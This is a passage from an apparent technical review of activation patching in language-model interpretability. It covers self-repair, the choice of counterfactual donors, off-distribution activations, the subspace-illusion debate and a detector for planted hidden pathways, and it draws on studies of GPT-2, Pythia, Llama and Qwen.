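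Some apparent self-repair may therefore be an ordinary correction between neighbouring layers that weakens when it has less to correct. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. GPT-2 models still show self-repair, so this correction can't be its only cause. Much of the work on references and backup heads used GPT-2 small, so its results may not show how strongly later layers respond in newer models.

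### How the reference affects self-repair

The clearest evidence that self-repair depends on the reference comes from normalisation, which enlarges the remaining contributions when an ablation shortens the residual stream. Let S be the factor by which the model divides the stream before computing the logits, and S′ the same factor after the ablation. When no other component comes after the ablated head, Rushing and Nanda show that

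change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the correct answer's logit is originally 10 and ablating a head removes its direct effect of +0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. If S/S′ is 1.06, it changes by 0.60 − 0.53 = +0.07, so the logit rises even though the head's direct effect was positive.

One experiment compared three references on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most directly to the correct answer. Normalisation amplified the remaining logits on 90.66% of these tokens with random resampling, 98.75% with the mean and 100% with zeros. Normalisation was the only possible source of self-repair in this layer, and zeroing another head there sometimes raised the correct logit even though that head contributed positively to it.

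The difference between references varies by head. In GPT-2 small, zeroing one head changed the scale much more than the other two references did, while all three had similar effects for another head. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed during the ablation.

Across several models, they estimate that normalisation under random resampling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough guide because they looked only at tokens with large direct effects and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. The figure doesn't contradict the 4.5% limit that Ahmad and colleagues reported, because that limit was a share of the compensation and came from swaps between true and false statements.

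Neither Rushing and Nanda nor *The Hydra Effect* reports how the reference affects compensation by later heads and neurons, though it could plausibly matter. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a head may signal that its task is complete, which keeps later heads from repeating the task. A zero or a mean might remove that signal and activate those later heads, while a random donor could insert the signal along with the wrong answer. The later heads would then stay inactive, and the patched head would look more important.

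An optimal constant should tend to have the opposite effect. Gradient descent moves towards whichever value lets the rest of the model perform best, even if that value activates a backup. If the backup can fully replace the head, the optimal gap will be close to zero, even if the model relies on the head in every ordinary run.

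## Counterfactual inputs matched to each instance

Replacing an activation with one from a random input, or with a fitted constant, removes all of its information about the current input. A matched counterfactual comes from a prompt that differs from the current one in a single property, so using it is only a partial ablation that removes as little information as possible.

### Building a matched pair

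The researcher picks the property to change, replaces the words that express it with others of the same kind, and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The original and counterfactual prompts should have the same number of tokens, because the researcher patches position by position and each position should have the same role in both.

Zhang and Nanda built 145 such pairs from existing collections of factual prompts. One pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", with the answers "Paris" and "Kyoto". GPT-2's tokenizer splits each prompt into 11 tokens. Both are ordinary prompts, so either can be the donor. Zhang and Nanda used every pair in both directions.

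The prompts in a pair can also differ only in word order. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied prompts that show three-token patterns and leave the last one unfinished. In an ABA pattern the third token repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. Swapping the first two tokens of "a b a" gives "b a a", which ends in the same token but follows the other rule. Because the correct answer is the same in both prompts, any change in output from patching between them must come from the difference in rule.

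If a component has the same activation on both prompts, patching replaces that activation with an identical value, so the measured effect is zero however much the model depends on the component. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish the two leaders, but not components that only encode that the answer should be a country. Finding those requires prompts that ask for different things, such as one that asks which city the Colosseum is in and another that asks which country.

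### What different IOI prompts trace

In the IOI task, a single sentence can be paired with many different counterfactuals. The original prompt mentions John, Mary and then John again, and the answer is "Mary". Most of the alternatives below come from Heimersheim and Nanda.

| Names in the counterfactual | Answer | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| John, Alice, John | Alice | The value of the correct name |
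| Alice, Mary, Alice | Mary | The value of the repeated name |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | Which name is correct, and its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Which name is correct, but not its position |
| Mary, John, John | Mary | The positions of the two names |
| John, Mary, Alice | None | Whether any name repeats |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | All of the above |

Suppose a head's output depends only on whether a name appears twice. The output would be the same for the original and the first five alternatives, so patching between them would make the head look irrelevant. Only the last two alternatives, where no name repeats, could show the head's effect.

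For the pair that changes only position, a patch's effect is better measured by the raw change in the logit difference. Both prompts have the answer "Mary", so their logit differences should be similar, and a score that divides by the gap between them would be meaningless. In "Mary, John, John", the S-inhibition heads' position signal marks the second name, which in the original prompt is Mary. Patching that signal into the original prompt should therefore make the name movers attend less to the correct answer, which would change the logit difference.

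### Gaussian noising and token replacement on factual recall

Zhang and Nanda were the first to systematically compare matched counterfactuals with Gaussian noising. For Gaussian noising, they added noise to the embeddings of selected tokens, with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. For the matched counterfactuals, they replaced the same tokens with similar ones, a method called token replacement. Both experiments used denoising, which patches a clean activation into a corrupted run, so the corruption method determined the state of that run.

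On the 145 factual pairs, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time in GPT-2 XL, at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. Meng and colleagues had found a similar peak and concluded that MLP blocks in the early and middle layers recall facts. With token replacement, the peak barely stood out, whether the metric was probability or the logit difference. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

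The prominent peak in the earlier work depended on restoring several MLP blocks together as well as on the noise. When Zhang and Nanda restored one block at a time, neither corruption method gave a strong peak in the middle layers. With noise and the probability metric, restoring a window of three, five or ten blocks together gave a peak 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects.

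Zhang and Nanda don't claim that noise exaggerates the role of these layers. One possible reason for the gap is that answers compete. In the Kinkakuji run, the restored blocks have to outweigh intact evidence for "Kyoto" in the rest of the model. A noised run may contain little evidence for any city, so the same blocks can have a larger effect.

Arithmetic gave the opposite result. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, two solved problems followed by a third to complete. They either added noise to the two numbers in the last problem or replaced them with other random numbers, then restored single MLP blocks at the final token. Token replacement gave the sharper result for addition and subtraction, with up to four times the concentration, but the two methods nearly matched for multiplication. Zhang and Nanda describe the results' sensitivity to the corruption method as rather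 unpredictable.

The metric can sharpen the arithmetic peak further. An earlier study of arithmetic used a score that divides by the probability of the correct answer in the corrupted run. Token replacement makes this probability tiny, so the score greatly magnifies small differences between layers.

### Which heads each method finds

For the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", either adding noise to it or replacing it with "Mary". They restored one head of GPT-2 small at a time over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table includes induction heads, which also help the model detect the repeated name.

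| Metric | Detected with both methods | Only with replacement | Only with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 S-inhibition heads, 1 name mover, 1 induction head, 2 negative name movers | None | 1 duplicate token head |
| Probability | 2 S-inhibition heads, 1 induction head, 1 negative name mover | 1 S-inhibition head, 1 name mover | 2 duplicate token heads, 1 negative name mover |
| KL divergence | 2 S-inhibition heads, 1 induction head, 2 negative name movers | 1 S-inhibition head, 1 name mover | 1 duplicate token head |

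The methods disagree on every metric, but how much they disagree varies widely by metric. With the logit difference, the lists differ by one head out of eight, and a small change in the cut-off could add or remove a borderline head. Every detected head belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, though both methods missed much of it.

Part of the disagreement under the probability metric arises because a probability can't fall below zero. After token replacement, the correct name has an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a negative name mover can lower it by at most 0.03. That is barely enough to reach the cut-off, and one of the two heads went undetected. Noise leaves the probability at 0.13, so restoring a negative head can lower it further.

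The methods diverged more on the Greater-Than task. With token replacement, which changed the last two digits of the starting year to "01", Zhang and Nanda detected mostly heads that earlier studies had also found. The results with noise were scattered, and one head appeared to help the model when measured by probability but to hurt it when measured by logit difference. In a small model that completes Python documentation, both methods found the same two main heads under all three metrics, but noise with the logit difference also flagged several others.

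### Evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise creates internal states unlike those the model normally produces. To test this, they measured the name movers' attention from the end of the IOI sentence. In clean runs, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Token replacement preserved this pattern but swapped the two names' roles. With noise, the weight on the correct name fell to 0.26, and the other name received 0.21.

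The name movers might split their attention almost evenly between the two names because nothing in the run identifies the repeated one. But the two weights add up to only 0.47, less than the correct name alone received in a clean run, so some attention must have moved to other tokens. Missing information about the repeated name doesn't obviously explain that shift.

Restoring the S-inhibition heads gives stronger evidence. These heads largely determine where the name movers attend, so their clean activations should bring the behaviour back. With token replacement, the rescaled logit difference reached 1.04, where 1 means full recovery, and the name movers' attention returned almost to normal. With noise, the score reached only 0.49 and the attention pattern did not recover. If noise had removed only the signal that these heads carry, restoring them should have worked in both cases. Zhang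 and Nanda suggest that noise also reaches the name movers by other routes.

Results for one of the duplicate token heads support the same conclusion. Noise largely removed the head's usual attention from the second "John" to the first, and restoring its clean output appeared to make performance worse, although the head normally helps the model. Noise may disrupt this head especially strongly because it is in the first layer and reads the noised embedding directly.

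Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in one small model. Gaussian noising also has a practical weakness. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if the noise is only slightly weaker than in the original factual study, the model can still answer correctly, which leaves little for a patch to restore.

### Which tokens to change

The results of token replacement also depend on which tokens the researcher replaces. In the main IOI experiment, Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" and detected at most one of the three name movers. They then kept that token and replaced the two earlier names with random ones, turning "John, Mary, John" into, for example, "Alice, Bob, John". With the logit difference as the metric, restoring single heads detected all three name movers and both negative name movers. It detected no other heads, so it missed the S-inhibition heads.

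This may be because "Mary" is still in the corrupted sentence when only the second "John" changes. Restoring an S-inhibition head can then direct all the name movers back to "Mary", while restoring one name mover corrects only that head's contribution. The large effects of the S-inhibition heads also raise the standard deviation, which makes it harder for a name mover to pass the cut-off.

Replacing the earlier names with "Alice" and "Bob" removes "Mary" from the sentence. An S-inhibition head can still direct attention to the second name, but the name movers will then copy "Bob". Only heads whose clean output already contains "Mary" can restore the answer.

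Gaussian noise on the two earlier names also revealed all three name movers under all three metrics. In this experiment, the choice of tokens mattered more than the choice between noise and replacement, except that token replacement with the probability metric revealed only one name mover.

### Moving an answer's letter or its text

Multiple-choice questions offer a similar choice. In an example from *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, the prompt states that an object is white and then asks for its colour. Option A is "white" and option B is "grey". The researcher can swap the two letters or the two words. Both changes make B the correct letter, but only swapping the words moves "white" to second place in the list.

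The study patched the residual stream at the line break after an option, where the model has just read the option's letter and text. A swap puts the original letter and text in different options, so the researchers inserted the clean activation at the line break after each of those two options. The scores below show how much of the clean answer's logit returned, where 1 is full recovery.

| Counterfactual | Clean activation inserted at | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B |
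|---|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped | The option with the same text | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Letters swapped | The option with the same letter | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Texts swapped | The option with the same text | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Texts swapped | The option with the same letter | 0.18 | 0.91 |

The place of insertion hardly mattered in either model when the letters were swapped, but it mattered in both, in opposite directions, when the texts were swapped. A study that used only letter swaps would not have shown this difference between the models.

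The activation may contain useful information despite the low score of 0.18. The researchers also trained a linear classifier to read from the residual stream whether an option was correct, and then patched only the direction this classifier used. Recovery in Llama rose from 0.18 to 0.75, possibly because the rest of the activation had conflicted with the text already in the receiver, as can happen with random donors. In Qwen, the narrower patch lowered recovery from 0.91 to 0.38, so patching less of the activation isn't always better.

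### Controls for what the donor supplies

A patch can move the output towards the donor's answer without carrying the property being studied. It might instead carry the finished answer, depend on words the two prompts share, or disrupt the receiver. Several studies from 2026 use extra donors to test these explanations.

| Donor | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Same answer as the receiver, but a different value of the property | The patch only copies a finished answer |
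| Same rule as the receiver, but a different input | Any change of input would have the same effect |
| Same rule as the matched donor, but entirely different tokens | The effect depends on words that donor and receiver share |
| A correct and an incorrect example from another problem | The effect is general disruption |

*Test, then Route* (2026) uses the first kind of control. The receiver's rule is to output "dog" if a condition holds and "cat" otherwise, and in the receiver the condition does hold. The study varies both the condition and the rule in the donor, which leads to different predictions for the patched output.

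| Donor | Donor's answer | Output if the patch carries the condition | Output if the patch carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule, condition false | cat | cat | cat |
| Reversed rule, condition true | cat | dog | cat |
| Reversed rule, condition false | dog | cat | dog |

An ordinary matched pair uses only the first of these donors, for which both explanations predict "cat". The other two donors distinguish between the explanations at every layer. The donor with the reversed rule and a false condition has the same answer as the receiver, so if patching from it changes the output to "cat", the patch can't have copied the donor's answer.

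A similar problem arises when a patch replaces one number in a calculation. Suppose the receiver computes 1 + 2 and the researcher patches in the first number from 5 + 2. If the model outputs 7, it could have added the new number to its own 2 or copied the donor's answer. With 5 + 4 as the donor, the model would output 7 if it added and 9 if it copied.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) ran both kinds of test. With ordinary donors, the output followed the donor in 316 to 380 of 512 cases per run. This could happen either because the model combined the donor's ingredient with the receiver's own or because it copied the donor's output. The paper then used donors with a different answer and looked at the cases that could distinguish these explanations. The main models combined the ingredients in 1,969 of 1,994 such cases and copied the donor's output in 12. A further set of models combined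 them in 1,050 of 1,257 cases and copied the output in 99, so copying was rare there but not negligible.

*Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) instead varied the donor's inputs one at a time. The answer in that study depends on three variables, N, B and D, and the patch replaced information travelling from a token of D to the output. When donors differed only in D, the output matched the donor's answer 67.6% of the time on average. Donors that differed in N or B did not transfer their answers, so the route does not carry the donor's answer in general. The strength of the effect varied across the three training runs, and in one of them only 42.7% of outputs matched the donor.

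*Which Differences Matter?* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used both same-rule and same-answer donors. Each prompt contains an arithmetic rule and some numbers, and the main donors differ from the receiver in both rule and numbers. If a patch transfers only the rule, the model should apply the donor's rule to the receiver's numbers. None of the selected patches did this reliably better than the controls.

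The result is weak evidence that the model does not use the rule information at those points. The patches changed the activations by less than 5% of their length on average and changed at most 1.6% of the answers. The untrained model also answered under 40% of the original questions correctly, so it may often have failed to apply the rule even without a patch.

### Donors with different words or from another problem

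Wessel tested whether a patch's effect depends on the donor and receiver prompts sharing tokens. The donor prompts contained ten examples of a rule, and the receiver prompts contained one. The matched donor ended with the receiver's example, while the shuffled-token donor followed the same rule but shared no tokens with the receiver. Wessel patched a group of heads that appear to extend the pattern and measured accuracy on the ABA rule.

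| Model | No patch | Matched donor | Shuffled-token donor | All circuit heads, matched donor | Random heads, matched donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 94.5% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 95.5% | 30.0% |

In Llama, the shuffled-token donor worked as well as the matched one. In Gemma it kept about 69% of the gain and in Qwen about 52%, so shared tokens account for part of the matched result in those models. Patching random heads tests whether any activations from a longer prompt would help. This raised accuracy by 7 points in Llama, so some of Llama's improvement may not depend on the chosen heads.

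A shuffled donor can also supply misleading content. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) studies prompts that give familiar words new definitions. Patches from the same item restored roughly 100% or more of the behaviour, while patches from other items had a negative effect on average. This shows that a patch's effect depends on the item it comes from. But the negative scores may partly reflect the insertion of a wrong definition as well as the loss of the right one.

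General disruption is harder to rule out, because it can look like a transfer of information. Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, asked nine mixture-of-experts models to judge whether a step in a mathematical solution was correct. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Du and colleagues measured each judgment on a scale where positive numbers favour "incorrect", then swapped the router's scores between a correct and an erroneous solution.

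Suppose the correct solution scores −2 and the erroneous one +2. A patch that damages the computation might bring these scores to −0.5 and +0.5. The model has only become less certain, but each score has moved 1.5 points towards the other, as it would if the patch had transferred information about whether the donor solution was correct.

To distinguish between the two explanations, Du and colleagues kept the receiver fixed and patched in activations from either a correct or an erroneous solution to another problem. If the patch only disrupts the receiver, both donors should give about the same score. If it carries information about correctness, the erroneous donor should push the score further towards "incorrect".

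Swapping the router's scores at every layer moved the judgments towards the donor's label in all nine models. But with the receiver held fixed, correct and erroneous donors had reliably different effects in only one model, GPT-OSS-20B. In six models, the plausible difference between donors was less than 15% of the original shift. Classifiers could predict correctness from the router's scores in all eight models tested, so the scores contained this information even though patching rarely transferred it.

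The same test can detect such an effect, since it found a difference in eight of the nine models when Du and colleagues patched the residual stream at one layer. But correct and erroneous steps also differ in wording, so the researchers also compared pairs of donors that had the same label but differed in how typical of an error a text classifier rated their wording. In OLMoE, this difference in wording produced about two-thirds of the apparent effect of correctness.

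### Where matched pairs fall short

Matched pairs suit tasks where a few tokens determine a short answer. When a model writes an essay or solves a problem over several paragraphs, changing one property usually changes the wording and length too. Many responses may be acceptable, so there is no single pair of answers to compare. Zhang and Nanda accept Gaussian noising as a fallback when no suitable replacement tokens exist.

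Researchers can align texts of different lengths by position. When Du and colleagues patched whole solution steps, they matched the first and last tokens and spread the donor's other positions evenly between them, reusing some where necessary. They note that tokens paired this way needn't have the same meaning. A number might therefore receive an activation from an operator, and the resulting change would partly reflect the mismatch.

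Strict matching can also limit the study to cases that the model handles well. To identify important heads, Wessel kept only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. In an extra test with letter patterns, one condition had no usable pairs with one example and only four with two examples. The remaining pairs can't show what happens inside the model when it answers incorrectly.

The location of a patch also affects what it can show. In an early layer, the residual stream at a changed token still contains mostly information about that token. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* acknowledges that patching an early layer at every position where two prompts differ is therefore close to replacing the input text. Such a patch would restore the clean answer in almost any model, so full recovery reveals little about how the model computes it.

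A matched donor can also leak information it shares with the receiver. When Wessel patched prompts with no examples, each donor ended with the same unfinished pattern as the receiver, so both had the same correct answer. Wessel points out that the heads that retrieve the answer token alone raised Gemma's accuracy on the ABA rule to only 17.5%, compared with 56.0% for the larger group of heads. Simple copying is therefore an unlikely explanation there. It is more plausible in Qwen on the ABB rule, where the retrieval heads alone reached 60.0%, compared with 85.0% for the larger group. Wessel used the shuffled-token control only for the heads that extend the pattern, so it can't rule out copying by the retrieval heads.

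*Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer* (2026) shows how such a leak can mislead researchers. In the study, models answer questions about text in images in several languages, with activations patched in from the English version of the same question. The output often switches to Latin script and sometimes contains the correct English answer. A researcher might conclude from this that the model already had the answer and struggled only with the language.

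With English donors from different questions, 52% to 83% of the output was still in Latin script. The exact-match rate for the correct English answer was 4.1% to 25.5% with matched donors but at most 0.8% with these, so the matched donors had probably supplied the correct answer.

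## Activations the model never produces on its own

Patching inserts an activation from one input into a run on another, so even when the two inputs are closely matched, later layers may receive a combination of activations that the model doesn't produce on ordinary inputs. Such off-distribution activations can trigger a response that has little to do with how the model usually works, even if the output changes exactly as the researcher predicted.

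Researchers encountered this problem earlier in input attribution, which is used to identify the words or pixels behind a model's answer. Input attribution methods often delete words or replace them with fixed values. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argued for replacements that keep the input similar to real data.

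### How a patched state can be unnatural

The inserted vector may be unlike anything the component produces. Examples include the zeroed register tokens in the DINO study and very large edits. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

An ordinary vector can also conflict with its surroundings, as in the spoofing that random donors can cause.

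Replacing only part of a vector creates a further risk, because two ordinary parts may never occur together. Grant and colleagues construct a layer that reads four numbers and answers according to the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On every natural input h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel and the answer depends only on h₃ and h₄.

| State | Vector | y |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 |
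| Donor | (3, 3, −1, −1) | −1 |
| Receiver with the donor's h₂ | (1, 3, 1, 1) | −1 |
| Receiver with the donor's h₁ | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 3 |

Swapping h₂ alone reproduces the donor's answer, so h₂ appears to carry it. Swapping h₁ alone moves y in the opposite direction. Each value in the patched vectors occurs on real inputs, but h₁ and h₂ are always equal on those inputs. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation of this kind unlikely in practical models, though it could arise when the inputs vary in only a few directions.

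### Why partial swaps leave the natural region

Partial swaps can produce unnatural vectors even without cancellation. To prove this, suppose a component's natural activations for one class fill a disc with centre c and radius r.

1. Choose a donor at the right-hand edge of the disc, c + (r, 0).
2. Choose a receiver at the top edge, c + (0, r).
3. Take the first coordinate from the donor and the second from the receiver. The result is c + (r, r).
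4. Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²), or about 1.41r, so it lies outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues extend this to other shapes. If every swap stayed inside the natural region, a researcher could build any combination of permitted coordinate values by swapping one coordinate at a time, so the region would have to contain them all. The only convex shape that does is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For any other convex shape, patching between some pair of natural points produces a point outside it.

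The proof shows that some swaps land outside the region, but not how often this happens. If natural points are spread evenly over the disc, only about 9.5% of random swaps land outside it. Almost every swap lands off the rim if the natural points lie only there. Replacing the whole vector avoids this particular problem because the result is the donor's own vector.

Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common methods move activations in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

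- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between two class means to an activation. It swaps the class part and keeps the instance part, so it imitates a matched counterfactual without needing a second prompt. They tested it on 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama 3 8B.
- **Sparse autoencoder reconstruction** replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximate copy of it. They compared 2,000 copies with natural activations from layer 25 of the same model.
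- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** uses gradient descent to find a subspace, a set of directions in the activation, whose contents a researcher can swap to get the output that a hypothesis predicts. They compared 1,000 patched activations with natural ones.

Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points in one set must travel to form the other. For all three methods, patched activations were farther from natural activations than two sets of natural activations were from each other, even though the swaps in the replicated DAS and mean-difference experiments usually produced the predicted answers. They stress that this divergence doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

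### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some unnatural changes have no effect on the computation. If the next step multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and W sends the change v to zero, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

Grant and colleagues call this divergence harmless. The same applies to a stack of later layers if adding v never changes their output on the states of interest. Suppose, for example, that two variables normally rise and fall together, and later layers use only the sign of the second. Combining a high value of the first with a low positive value of the second creates a pair that never occurs, but the output stays the same.

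Whether divergence is harmless depends on what the researcher is claiming. A change that does not affect the final output can still alter the activations in an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but influences the output after the patch. Grant and colleagues construct an example with four inputs and three units, each of which outputs 0 when its sum is negative:

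unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs A if its units' activations sum to a positive number and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The mean of the A states minus the mean of the B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a B state should change the output to A.

| State | Vector | Units 1, 2, 3 | Total |
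|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| First B state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second B state | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, so a researcher who looked only at the answers could not tell that they work through different units. The first works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, while the second works through unit 1, which a natural A state also uses.

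Grant and colleagues also project the patched vectors onto the line between the two A states. The network's answer goes back to B, which they take as confirmation that the original effect came from divergence. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both vectors project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the mean of the two A states, where the total is 0. The network would therefore classify class A's own mean as B, so the projection would have undone the effect of any patch it moved to that point.

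A hidden pathway can also change the network's behaviour in ways that appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the network has a third answer, C, and a separate context signal that favours it. After the first patch, the network answers A when that signal is below 0.75 and C when it is above. On natural inputs, the threshold for C is at least 1.25. Tests with a weak context signal would not reveal this change, which Grant and colleagues call dormant.

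Adding a penalty to DAS can reduce divergence by pulling each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy. In an artificial ten-class task, training on the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with 99.9% accuracy compared with 99.7% under ordinary DAS.

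Across 30 training runs on artificial tasks, subspaces with more divergence transferred worse to classes outside their training set. Divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. But low divergence doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. The penalty's target is also an average that the model may never produce.

### The subspace illusion and the reply to it

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had shown how a search for subspaces can find a hidden pathway. Patching along a direction v of length 1 changes the receiver's activation to

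patched = receiver + (p_donor − p_receiver) × v

where p is the amount of each activation that lies along v. The patch can succeed because v combines two directions with different roles. One differs between donor and receiver but has no effect on later layers. The other could affect the output but has the same value on both inputs, so it is normally dormant.

Their toy network copies a number x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ carries the answer on natural inputs, since h₁ has no effect and h₂ is always 0. Take a receiver with x = 1, a donor with x = 5, and the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patch detects the difference in h₁ and writes half of it into each of the first two positions:

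(1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The output matches the donor's even though h₃ still has the receiver's value. Swapping the whole hidden state would give (5, 0, 5), which also produces 5, but through the path the model normally uses.

Makelov and colleagues argue that this should be common in MLP blocks, where many directions among the hidden neurons have no effect on the block's output. In GPT-2 small, they found a single direction in an MLP block that seemed to carry the IOI position signal, although Wang and colleagues had found that the block contributed almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues also found similar directions for factual recall and showed that patching along one is roughly equivalent to a small edit to the model's weights. This could explain why such edits can change a fact even in layers that don't appear to store it.

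They still see a use for subspace patching. They also found a direction for the IOI position signal that passed further tests of its role in the model, and they argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to both the concept of an illusion and the evidence for it. They focus on the test for an illusion, which patches along only the part of v that affects the next step and checks whether the effect shrinks.

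In the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1) selects h₃ and is genuine, but the test keeps only the part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the original change remains. The same calculation for the misleading direction gives an output of 2.6, with 40% of the change remaining, so the test makes the genuine direction look worse than the misleading one.

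This objection depends on whether the method rescales the surviving part to length 1. Wu and colleagues report that the original code does, and they expect this to strengthen their case. In this network, however, rescaling restores the output to 5 for both directions, so the test would flag neither. The network has only one output, so only one direction can affect it. We therefore can't infer much from either result about a real MLP block with hundreds of outputs.

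Wu and colleagues agree that the geometry will be common, but they see it as a fact about how networks spread information across neurons and think "illusion" is the wrong word. Whether the word fits depends on the claim being made. The toy patch supports the claim that a direction can control the output, but it is misleading as evidence that the network uses that direction on natural inputs, because h₂ is always 0 on those inputs.

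Wu and colleagues' objection to the evidence is stronger. In the MLP blocks of GPT-2, the patches produced the predicted answer in only 0.0% to 4.2% of cases, while the model itself solved 91.6% of the task. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and report about 85% for DAS in their own study of a larger model. Makelov and colleagues relied on the change in logit difference, which can be substantial even when the answer stays the same. Their experiments therefore show that such directions can shift the output, but are weaker evidence that the directions often produce convincing false successes.

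### Planting hidden pathways to test a detector

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches rely on hidden pathways, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted their own in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They set each pathway's threshold just above the highest value it received on any test prompt, so it stayed inactive until an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state.

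The two tasks were to choose "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that" and "is" or "are" after prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet". In about 1.4 million interventions, Liu and Chen patched whole activations, added mean differences of varying strength, and swapped directions found by DAS. They then repeated each intervention with the planted pathways switched off. If a successful intervention no longer produced the intended answer, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

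Three of the four kinds of pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. The fourth spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each one within its range, so only the combination was unusual.

Their detector, hidden-pathway contribution, tests what happens after the patch:

1. Run natural prompts and record, for each answer, the range of values that every later MLP neuron takes at the final token.
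2. Run the patched input and note the answer.
3. Run it again, forcing each of those neurons into its natural range for that answer.
4. Divide the loss in logit difference by the model's typical logit difference on natural prompts.

If the logit difference is 4 in the patched run and 1 in the forced run, and the typical value is 3, the score is 1. One variant first projects the later activations onto a flat approximation of similar natural activations. This can remove unusual combinations as well as extreme values.

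The table shows each method's AUROC for separating wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. "Distance" is how far the patched activation is from a local approximation of the natural activations.

| Model and task | Distance, out-of-range pathways | Forced ranges, out-of-range pathways | Forced ranges, in-range pathways | Projection and forced ranges, in-range pathways |
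|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, he/she | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B, he/she | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B, he/she | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, he/she | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2, is/are | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, is/are | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, is/are | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
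| Qwen2.5-7B, is/are | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

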